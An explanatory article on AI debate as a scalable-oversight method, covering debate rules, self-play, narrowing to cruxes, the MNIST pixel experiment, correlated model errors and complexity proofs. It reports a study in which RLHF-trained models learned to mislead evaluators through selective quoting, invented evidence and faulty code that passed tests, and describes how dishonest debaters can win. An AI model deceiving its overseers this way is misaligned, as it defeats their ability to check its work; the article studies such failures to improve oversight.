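# AI debate as an alignment method: judges, cruxes and whether structured debate reveals truth

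## What debate is for and how the game is played

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Developers can use the verdict as a reward for training the debaters or as a check on one answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI, and most later experiments use variants of their game.

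In a separate technique called "multi-agent debate", several models discuss a question in rounds and then vote, to improve their own answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, rightly distinguish this from debate before a judge, because it doesn't involve a weaker party trying to supervise a stronger one.

### Why human approval is not enough

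The standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the assistant towards outputs the reward model scores highly. This trains the assistant to win approval, which tracks correctness only as far as the raters can tell right from wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that past that point, the model learns to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

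Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that ordinary training methods can make models better at convincing people without making them much more accurate. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then paid people to check the outputs, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for programs, but correctness barely changed. When the reward model imitated human judgements of the question-answering task, evaluators accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1 percent after it, on questions the model got wrong both times. The question-answering model had learned habits such as quoting selectively and inventing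 evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that still passed the evaluators' tests.

The short time limit probably inflates these numbers, since someone with an afternoon would catch more. But raters in real training pipelines usually have limited time too, and extra time may not help much once a system's work goes beyond what the rater understands.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. Bowman's goal, in the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, is to get language models to correctly answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. For oversight to be scalable, the help a supervisor gets must improve along with the systems being supervised. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, want training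 methods that do this by using the AI's own growing abilities to keep human feedback accurate.

Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise, and propose debate for the hardest. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate, but a person can still recognise a good result, as when an oddly built robot does a backflip. In harder cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, so one might train a system to point out flaws. Somebody then has to check those criticisms, which may also be flawed, as may any criticism of them. Debate turns this regress into a game in which one system argues for an answer, the other points out flaws, and they continue until the person knows enough to decide.

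### The rules

The simplest version has five parts.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: what one debater gains, the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

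The judge also needs an instruction about what counts as winning. Irving and colleagues suggest, as an example, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The rules don't require either debater to lie. Both may defend the same answer, and a debater may say that the question is too hard if it can defend that position against its opponent.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one debater solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution. A weaker judge model then votes eight times. The solver's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*, so if six votes favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the rewards always sum to one, each side can gain only if the other loses, and the players should play as they would if the rewards summed to zero.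 Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies.

### One game, played through

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. The judge can't easily fault this answer on its own because he doesn't know whether a better one exists. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would give Bob the win. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska now looks right. Bob answers that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which makes Bali look better again unless Alice has a reply.

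The judge's opinion has changed twice since Bob's opening answer, and each time the judge could have felt quite sure. Irving and colleagues therefore end the game when a debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. By then the judge has to decide how long a passport takes, which is much easier than ranking every destination on earth.

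The debaters leave out most of what they could say about the holiday. Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, it is February, and Hawaii is warm and inside the United States. If Alice had dropped Alaska at her second turn and proposed Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to her first answer. This rule would be silly for friends planning a trip, but the game is for debaters who have trained until they open with their best answer and use their best arguments, so changing an answer amounts to admitting defeat.

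### Self-play, and why the debate can disappear

Debaters can be trained through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself, as the strongest Go and chess programs of the 2010s did. In debate, one model plays both Alice and Bob. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model gets a different prompt for each role, while the judge stays fixed. Self-play keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. It also raises the difficulty automatically. A debater needs only to beat a clumsy arguer at first, but its opponent improves as it does.

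In game theory, the usual answer to where this process should end up is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. Two people playing rock-paper-scissors at random are at an equilibrium, since neither could win more often by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They reason that a lie loses if the opponent can expose it to the judge, so a debater does better by telling the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, state the condition in terms of payoffs. If the rules guarantee the side with the correct answer a larger expected payoff, then self-play that rewards winning also rewards being right. These arguments don't establish whether training would settle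 at such an equilibrium or cycle between honesty and deceit.

Once training is over, the developers can stop the game after its second step, so a user asks a question and the model answers without a debate. In training, the debaters commit to their answers before they argue, so the reward for winning the argument also indirectly rewards the opening answer. In the holiday game, for example, Alice can beat a perfect opponent only by opening with the best destination. A well-trained model should therefore open with an answer it could defend against itself. Skipping the debate saves a lot of work, because nobody has to judge one for every query. During training, a model that predicts the judge's verdicts can also replace the human judge most of the time.

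The inference depends on how well the model was trained. A model that stopped improving well short of equilibrium may open with answers that a better opponent would have refuted. Developers who distrust an answer can still run the full debate on it.

### The claim everything rests on

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They also show in theory that, with perfect debaters and an idealised judge, the game can settle every problem in the complexity class PSPACE, but this result doesn't establish how real judges behave with real arguments.

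*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, restates the assumption as a slightly different claim, that it is easier for the agent to tell the truth than to lie. A debater might find the truth easy to state and still be unable to show the judge the flaw in the opponent's lie. The original version requires an honest debater both to find the flaw and to get the judge to recognise it. In the holiday game both are easy, because each reply is a plain fact that anyone could look up. The agenda also raises concerns about whether the assumption holds beyond easily checked facts, and whether people can judge well when the debaters are better at persuasion and deception than they are.

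Irving and colleagues consider it fine for a debate to fail with an honest admission that the question is too hard, but they think successful lies could be disastrous.

### How researchers test debate

Testing debate requires questions whose answers the experimenters know and, ideally, the judge does not. Experimenters usually take a multiple-choice question, keep the correct option and one wrong option, and assign a debater to defend each. The debater defending the correct answer is called honest and the other dishonest, regardless of what either model "believes". Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer.

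A judge's accuracy after a debate doesn't by itself show whether the debate helped, because guessing between two answers would score about 50 percent and the judge may have known the answer all along. So experimenters measure a judge-alone baseline, which is the judge's accuracy without help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and balance the groups so that about half of the judges start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. They can then count separately the judges whom the debate corrected and those whom it misled.

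The other standard comparison is consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer before the judge, with no opponent. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, with a consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in a situation structured like consultancy.

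Beating consultancy is fairly weak evidence for debate, though, because judges tend to side with whomever they hear. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72 percent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained the judge further on human verdicts to correct this. They also introduced a stronger baseline, double consultancy, in which two AIs argue for their answers without replying to each other. The judge reads both arguments, so any further gain from debate has to come from refutation, which is what the central claim is about. Kenton and colleagues say of their own 2024 results that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, and that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over the judge alone.

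Experiments also differ in who chooses the positions. With assigned positions, the experimenter tells each debater or consultant which answer to defend. This guarantees that somebody argues for the wrong answer, but it may make the protocol look better than it is, because most current models are trained to be honest and may lie badly on command. With open positions, the AI chooses. In the open debates that Kenton and colleagues studied in 2024, one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues also let the critic agree. Open positions are closer to how a developer would use debate, but a judge can score well on them just by agreeing with the AI. On the text-only questions without a hidden article, the model in the 2024 study chose correctly 84 percent of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 84 percent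 without catching any errors.

The last distinction concerns why the judge needs help. In 2018 no AI system was more capable than people at open-ended argument, so Irving and colleagues proposed using debaters who knew more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who reasoned better. In an information gap, the debaters can read evidence that the judge cannot see. Typically they read a long story, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. In a capability gap, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but reasons less well, as when a weak model judges an argument between strong ones about a mathematics problem.

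Debate may work across an information gap, where the judge has fewer facts than the debaters, and still fail across a capability gap, where the judge reasons less well than they do. A judge who has not read the story lacks facts, and a verified quotation supplies one that no debater can fake. Opponents who have reason to find rival passages will show the judge more of the story, so accuracy can rise without the judge getting any better at weighing arguments. Elasky and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the published gains, since debate's advantage over consultancy weakens once the judge can see the passage. Across a capability gap, the judge already has the facts, and the debaters can offer only reasoning. No one verifies a step of reasoning the way the software verifies a quotation, and the judge may be unable to follow the step that matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution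 for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the information gap a poor proxy for the capability gap because even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a lie too sophisticated for the judge's own reasoning.

Judges also start from different positions in the two kinds of test. In the story experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges began within five points of even odds in 91 percent of debates, so almost any evidence was an improvement. A weaker model that can see the whole problem may already do well alone, and debaters can then talk it out of a correct answer. Results from tests where the judge sees everything may not carry over to hidden text either, because even a judge who checks reasoning carefully can't consider a decisive passage that neither debater quotes. When Kenton and colleagues ran both kinds of test in 2024, debate generally beat the judge alone where the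 article was hidden, but results were mixed where everyone saw the same material.

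## How a debate narrows a question to one disputed claim

The holiday debate ended on how long it takes to get a passport, although the choice between Alaska and Bali also depends on the weather, the fares and other things. To settle the larger question from such a short exchange, the judge needs a reason to ignore everything the debaters left out. The proposed reason is that strong opponents will attack the weakest point in each other's case.

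### One path through a tree of arguments

The full case for an answer is a tree of arguments. The question is at the top and branches into every possible answer, then every objection to each answer, then every reply, and so on. This tree quickly grows too large for anyone to read. If debaters can choose from ten things to say at each of six turns, there are a million possible debates. An actual debate takes one branch at each turn, so it follows a single path from the question to the claim where the debaters stop.

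Irving and colleagues compare debate to the game of Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is evidence of how good the move is, because each player looked for the continuation that would hurt the other most. An amateur who couldn't assess any of the moves can still count the score at the end. Bob has the same reason to steer the debate towards the weakest part of Alice's case. If he is good at finding it and the judge sees nothing wrong there, the parts he passed over are probably sound too.

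Ideally, a debate narrows to a crux, a disputed claim whose truth would settle the larger disagreement. Debaters find it by attacking each other's arguments, though Jiang and colleagues have proposed that the two systems look for it together.

This narrowing depends on the opponent. Beth Barnes, who tested debate with human players while at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP that a transcript shouldn't necessarily convince a judge by itself. The judge also has to assume that unchallenged claims are correct, which is reasonable only if the opponent would have challenged a false one.

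To keep the debate on one path, the rules must let a debater win by refuting a single point. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered, so teams benefit from making more arguments than the other side has time to answer. If Bob had to answer everything, the debate would spread back out over the whole tree. Under Irving and colleagues' rule, he can ignore nine of Alice's points, show that the tenth is false, and win. Alice therefore does better to leave out anything she can't defend.

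Judges may find this rule unnatural. If Alice makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Bob shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still want to believe the moving one. Irving and colleagues expect judges to need explicit instructions about this.

### Counting primes by halving

Some arguments are long because they have many steps in sequence, as a calculation does, rather than many branches. A debater can shorten such an argument by stating the result at the halfway point. The opponent then says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half.

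Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting the primes in an enormous range, but it works the same way with small numbers. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she divides it | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
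| 9–12 | 2 primes | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 prime | 9 is prime, 10 is not | neither is prime | 9 |

The judge now checks whether 9 is prime, finds that it is 3 times 3, and gives Bob the win. After four halvings, the judge had to check one number instead of sixteen. Doubling the range adds one halving, so a range of about a million numbers needs twenty.

Alice can't escape by dividing her total differently. At each step the judge adds her two figures, and she loses at once if they don't make the total she claimed. If they do, and the total is false, at least one of the figures must also be false. Her error therefore remains after every halving, until it is confined to a single number. If she had said six and divided it correctly, Bob would have had no winning reply.

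Alice could also lose with a correct total. If she said six but put five primes in the lower half and one in the upper, Bob could narrow that mistake down to a single number just as easily. To be safe, she has to get the supporting claims right as well as the conclusion.

The procedure reduces the judge's work but not the debaters'. Bob has to know which half contains the error, and if he wrongly disputes 1–8, where Alice told the truth, she wins with a false total. A more serious problem is that in some arguments neither debater can locate the flaw, which is one of the ways dishonest debaters win.

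### What neither side disputes

Bob did not dispute Alice's count of the primes from 1 to 8, so the judge accepted it without counting them. A claim that both debaters accept in this way is a shared premise. The judge has some reason to trust it, because Bob wanted to win and could have won by exposing a false count.

Shared premises might even let a judge settle a dispute in a subject he doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that it is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, so the debaters keep going until they disagree about one inference:

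1. A certain "free functor", which leads from Set to Group, is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. A functor has only one left adjoint.
4. There is therefore only one such free functor.

Alice accepts the first three statements and calls the fourth a lie. The statements use terms from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but the judge doesn't need to know any to follow the inference. It has the same form as "the treasurer is the chair's deputy, there is only one chair, and a chair has only one deputy, so there is only one treasurer." If the first three statements are true, the fourth must be too, so Bob wins. Alice can't go on to reject the other statements one by one, because she began by saying where the first mistake was.

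Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and I think most will. A debater might slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw in a term the judge can't interpret. The judge may also lose track of the argument, because a person might be able to follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. That is enough in theory but could lead to many more errors in practice.

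Another of their examples shows how a debater can concede a point by staying silent. Alice and Bob see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. They may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel in the game. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep adding lies to cover this, until the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals to win.

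One pixel is enough because a debater can use it to expose any lie about colour. If Alice lies about a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he admits that she told the truth. Irving and colleagues played the game informally on a website they had built and found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when the players knew how to play. They left formal experiments for later.

### The digit experiment

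The 2018 paper included one formal experiment, without people or language. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues first trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few random pixels of the pen strokes. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four. They then stopped training the judge, because training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the correct digit during the game.

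In the debate, both players see the whole image. One names the correct digit, the other names a wrong one, and they take turns revealing a pixel until the judge has seen six, or four in the shorter game. The player whose digit the judge rates higher wins. A search program, rather than a trained debater, chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. For every image, the program played the game with each of the nine wrong digits, and the honest player got credit only if it won all nine games.

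| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, lie fixed in advance | Debate, lie free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

In the last column, the liar doesn't name a digit beforehand. The judge picks from all ten digits, and any wrong pick counts as a win for the liar. This removes most of the benefit of the four-pixel debate. When the honest player also had to move first, the judge was right only 51.0 percent of the time, barely better than with random pixels.

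The liar could choose any of the nine wrong digits in both versions, so the difference comes from when it had to choose. Against a fixed claim that a 4 is a 9, the honest player can look for pixels that separate those two digits. If the liar can change its claim, the honest player's two or three pixels have to count against all nine wrong digits at once.

Finding a crux in an ordinary argument depends on commitment for the same reason. Suppose Alice could revise her prime count after Bob disputed 9–16, and now said the extra prime was in 1–8. Bob would have to dispute that half instead, and she could then move the prime again. They would never get down to a single number.

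A debater can easily commit to a digit, but an argument in words may depend on hundreds of claims. Barnes told AXRP that she considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but gave up because there were too many. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a later solution called cross-examination. A debater can erase the opponent's memory of the current context and ask whether a statement is true. The opponent has to answer without knowing which answer would help, and the answer counts in the main debate.

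The rise from 59.4 to 88.9 percent partly reflects a weak comparison. The baseline uses randomly chosen pixels, while half the pixels in a debate are chosen by a player who knows the right answer and is trying to show it. A rerun called *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* adds a comparison with a single adviser, lets every protocol reveal the same number of image sections, and trains the judge on the kind of play it will face.

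Even with a better comparison, a game played with pixels leaves out much of what makes debate difficult. A player can choose a misleading pixel but can't fake one. The judge never has to follow an inference or interpret a sentence, and nobody relies on a shared premise. Kovařík and Carey analysed simple games in which debaters reveal features of the world in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), and argued that even these can reward confusing the judge or stalling to avoid a loss.

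The liar's successes also exposed a gap in the rules. OpenAI reported that the liar won 11.1 percent of games, and that claiming the digit was an 8 or a 9 worked best. Irving and colleagues think this is because players could reveal only pixels from the pen stroke. If the players disagreed about whether a digit was a 5 or an 8, one blank pixel where an 8 would have ink could have settled it, but the rules didn't let the honest player show that pixel to the judge.

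### Conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence

A conclusion can still be likely after one of the points supporting it is refuted. Suppose investigators want to know who wrote an anonymous letter. Ten features of its style are each twice as common in the suspect's letters as in other people's. If the features are independent and the investigators started at even odds, the odds that the suspect wrote it are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If Bob then shows that one feature is worthless as evidence, the odds fall to 512 to 1, and Alice is still almost certainly right that the suspect wrote the letter.

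Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point. Alice would then claim only that each feature doubles the odds, and Bob could attack a feature only if she had overstated its effect. They also suggest that Alice summarize all the evidence and that Bob be allowed to challenge any part of the summary. She might say "about a thousand to one" and then divide the features into two groups of five, each worth 32 to 1. Bob would dispute one group, and the debate would continue much as it did in the primes example.

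Bob may instead object that the features aren't independent. If all ten come from a single habit that the suspect shares with many other people, they should count as one feature, and the odds are only 2 to 1. Checking each feature separately wouldn't reveal the mistake, which is in multiplying the odds together. The judge would have to decide whether the multiplication was legitimate, which takes some understanding of probability. Irving and colleagues say their procedure works perfectly when the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, but acknowledge that it may not work in general.

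Statistical claims raise related difficulties. To dispute the average of a large data set, the debaters have to split the data into smaller and smaller groups, describe each one in terms the judge understands, and work out its average. Simulations with random events are harder still, because a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely improbable. For example, if a debater reports a thousand heads in a row, no single flip looks suspicious, so repeatedly halving the sequence won't expose a false one. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

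Some knowledge may not break into steps. An experienced researcher can often tell that a project will fail without being able to say why. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, warns that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. AI research may depend heavily on such judgement. Barnes explained to AXRP that, in principle, one debater could say how well a rule of thumb had worked on each half of its training data, and the other could dispute the claim about one half. But a model doesn't keep such records, so the debaters wouldn't know which half to dispute.

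### Premises the judge rejects

A judge may find a fact absurd even though both debaters know it is true. If Bob's case depends on that fact, Alice has an incentive to dispute it. She can also leave a false premise alone because the judge already believes it. The debaters therefore leave a claim undisputed when neither expects to gain by disputing it, so the undisputed claims might not match what the debaters believe.

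Telling the judge to accept every shared premise would help only with premises that Alice doesn't dispute. If she disputes one, Bob has to defend it to a sceptical judge in his remaining turns. People can revise their prior beliefs, as the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study did, and those judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. But Irving and colleagues could only hope that people were above whatever threshold debate requires.

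### Errors both debaters share

A false premise can also go unchallenged because neither debater knows that it is false. Suppose both believe that 91 is prime, when it is 7 times 13. If asked how many primes there are up to 100, both will say 26 instead of 25. The judge could easily check 91, but neither debater will bring it up. Self-play makes this more likely, because the debaters are copies of one model and have the same gaps in their knowledge.

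Competition should remove some of these errors. If one copy happens to challenge the number 91 during training, it wins the debate, and the reward makes it more likely to challenge similar numbers again. A model asked to attack an answer may also notice a mistake that it would have made if asked to give the answer itself. So the errors to worry about are those that the same model can't find even when it searches hard for them.

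*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes grew more alike as models improved. In addition, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge model might therefore make the same mistake as the debaters.

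Some of this agreement arises only because certain wrong answers are tempting. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by estimating, for each question, how strongly the other models in their set of 38 converged on the same wrong answer. Pairs of models still failed together more often than chance would predict. They also compared two models' writing by measuring how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their texts together. On a scale where zero means no more agreement than chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models therefore seems to reduce shared failure, but it doesn't make the models' errors independent.

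*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even stronger link in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. I put less weight on this figure because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a result that is more troubling for debate. In it, 67 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5, all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so a debate between any two of them would not have included a model that had solved any of the 17.

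A debater has to find an error rather than avoid making one, so studies of models checking answers are more relevant. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They estimated how much more often a model's answers would be right if a checker, either the same model or another, kept rejecting answers until it accepted one. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from a checker in a different family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or a closely related model. This may be partly because newer models already check their work while answering, so a second check has less to find. Unlike debaters, the checkers were also not rewarded for finding flaws.

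Using a different model as the opponent might therefore expose more errors, but there is little direct evidence. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. The study is a small, single-author preprint, and its records of the same-model reviews are incomplete.

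Pairing different models also has a cost, because the developer gives up the even match that self-play provides.

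## What the mathematical proofs say debate can settle

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. It shows exactly how hard a question two debaters could settle before a judge who can do very little alone. This result assumes that the judge is a computer program rather than a person, and that the debaters share no blind spots and always find the best argument available.

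### Four questions about a panel of switches

A judge might be shown a lamp connected to a panel of switches through a network of simple components called gates, and asked whether the lamp will light. The switches are already set, so he can find out by working through the gates one at a time. As the panel gets larger, the work grows only as a fixed power of its size, such as its square. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and usually treat it as feasible. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so it represents what the judge can decide alone.

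Now suppose nobody has set the switches, and the judge wants to know whether any setting lights the lamp. A panel of 100 switches has about 10³⁰ settings, and no known method always avoids an enormous search. But if an adviser finds a setting that works, the judge can easily test it without having to trust the adviser. NP is the class of problems for which a judge can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. If the adviser offers no setting, the judge learns little, because one may still exist.

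A harder question needs a second adviser. Half the switches are red and half are blue, and the judge wants to know whether some setting of the red switches keeps the lamp lit however someone sets the blue ones. If a single adviser proposed a red setting, the judge would have to try every blue setting against it. So Alice, who says yes, sets the red switches. Bob, who says no, then sets the blue ones, and the judge checks the lamp. If Alice is right, she can choose a setting that keeps the lamp lit whatever Bob does; otherwise, Bob can put it out whatever she chooses.

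This question has the form "there is an x such that for every y", and the order matters. Suppose there is one switch of each colour, and the lamp lights only when the two switches are in different positions. Alice moves first, so Bob can copy her position and keep the lamp dark, and the answer is no. If Bob had to move first, Alice could always light the lamp.

Alice and Bob can also take many turns, setting a few more switches each time. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include finding the winner of a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps if a description of its state stays short.

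| Who helps the judge | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P |
| One adviser | There is an x such that H(q, x) | NP |
| Two debaters, one turn each | There is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, polynomially many turns | There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … | PSPACE |

Here q is the question and H is the judge's final check. Irving and colleagues compare the first row to training a model on answers that people supply, and the second to reinforcement learning, in which people only have to recognise a good answer.

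Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different, though almost all complexity theorists believe they are. If they were the same, a polynomial-time judge could solve every problem in PSPACE without any debaters.

### The PSPACE theorem and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues' theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because a textbook result does most of the work. That result turns any PSPACE problem into something like the switch game. It supplies a polynomial-time check H and a number of turns n such that the answer to q is yes exactly when

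∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the debate, Alice chooses a value at each ∃ and Bob chooses one at each ∀. If the whole statement is true, Alice has a first move that leaves the rest true whatever Bob does next, and another such move at each later turn, until H returns 1. If the statement is false, Bob can keep it false in the same way. The debater with the right answer therefore wins.

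Debates of this kind can't settle questions outside PSPACE. A computer could work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn, erasing each before starting the next. This might take exponential time, but it would need only enough memory for one debate.

The theorem requires perfect play, which may take unlimited computing power. Alice may have to consider every possible continuation to choose her first move on a large panel. The theorem also requires a judge who never errs on the final step, since one misread lamp reverses the verdict.

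The words "one can choose" also assume that the judge's check, H, can be built to fit the problem, whereas a human judge comes with his own habits of reasoning. Nobody can write down H for a question such as where to go on holiday. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the theorem to suggest that a weak judge need not limit how capable the debaters can become.

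### Making honesty affordable

An honest debater may face an impossible amount of work. Alice and Bob could argue about a process of 2¹⁰⁰ steps in about 100 rounds by repeatedly halving it. But Alice must first state what the process looks like after 2⁹⁹ steps, which no real computer could work out. If she can't compute the truth, she can't defend it, and a liar who needs only a plausible story might beat her.

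*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids this by excluding the hardest problems. It covers tasks that take a polynomial number of steps, T, and that a patient person could check by reading every step. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to complete the task once, roughly T log T steps in the simplest versions, and the number of human judgements the judge needs doesn't grow with T. The honest debater can win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

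The definition requires completeness, which means that an honest debater can win when the claim is true, and soundness, which means that a dishonest one can't win when it is false. When human answers vary at random, neither condition can hold every time. The protocol for that case guarantees that the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. The majority verdict from about 130 independent repetitions of the debate would be right 99 percent of the time.

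The proofs model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The debaters predict from their training what people would say, while the judge asks an actual person, so only the judge's questions take human time.

The black box also helps explain why there are two debaters. A theorem Shamir published in 1992 shows that a single untrusted adviser can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But its proof turns the computation into algebra, which requires exact rules for every step. The theorem fails in general when the computation can query a black box, and nobody has exact rules for human judgement. With two competing debaters, the judge only needs to ask about the step they dispute.

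Suppose Alice drafts a long contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. She writes out her reasoning for every passage, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. A person then checks only that step. If Alice made a mistake anywhere, an honest Bob can find it by doing the task himself and comparing each of his steps with hers.

### Debating random events

Irving and colleagues left open how to expose a false report about random events, such as a claim that a coin landed heads a thousand times in a row. They considered fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question, which would make the process predictable in principle. But an honest debater might then have to predict exactly how a chaotic system responds to those numbers, which a real model probably couldn't learn to do. The opposing debater could also show a second plausible sequence with a different outcome,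 but a dishonest opponent could use the same reply against a fair sample.

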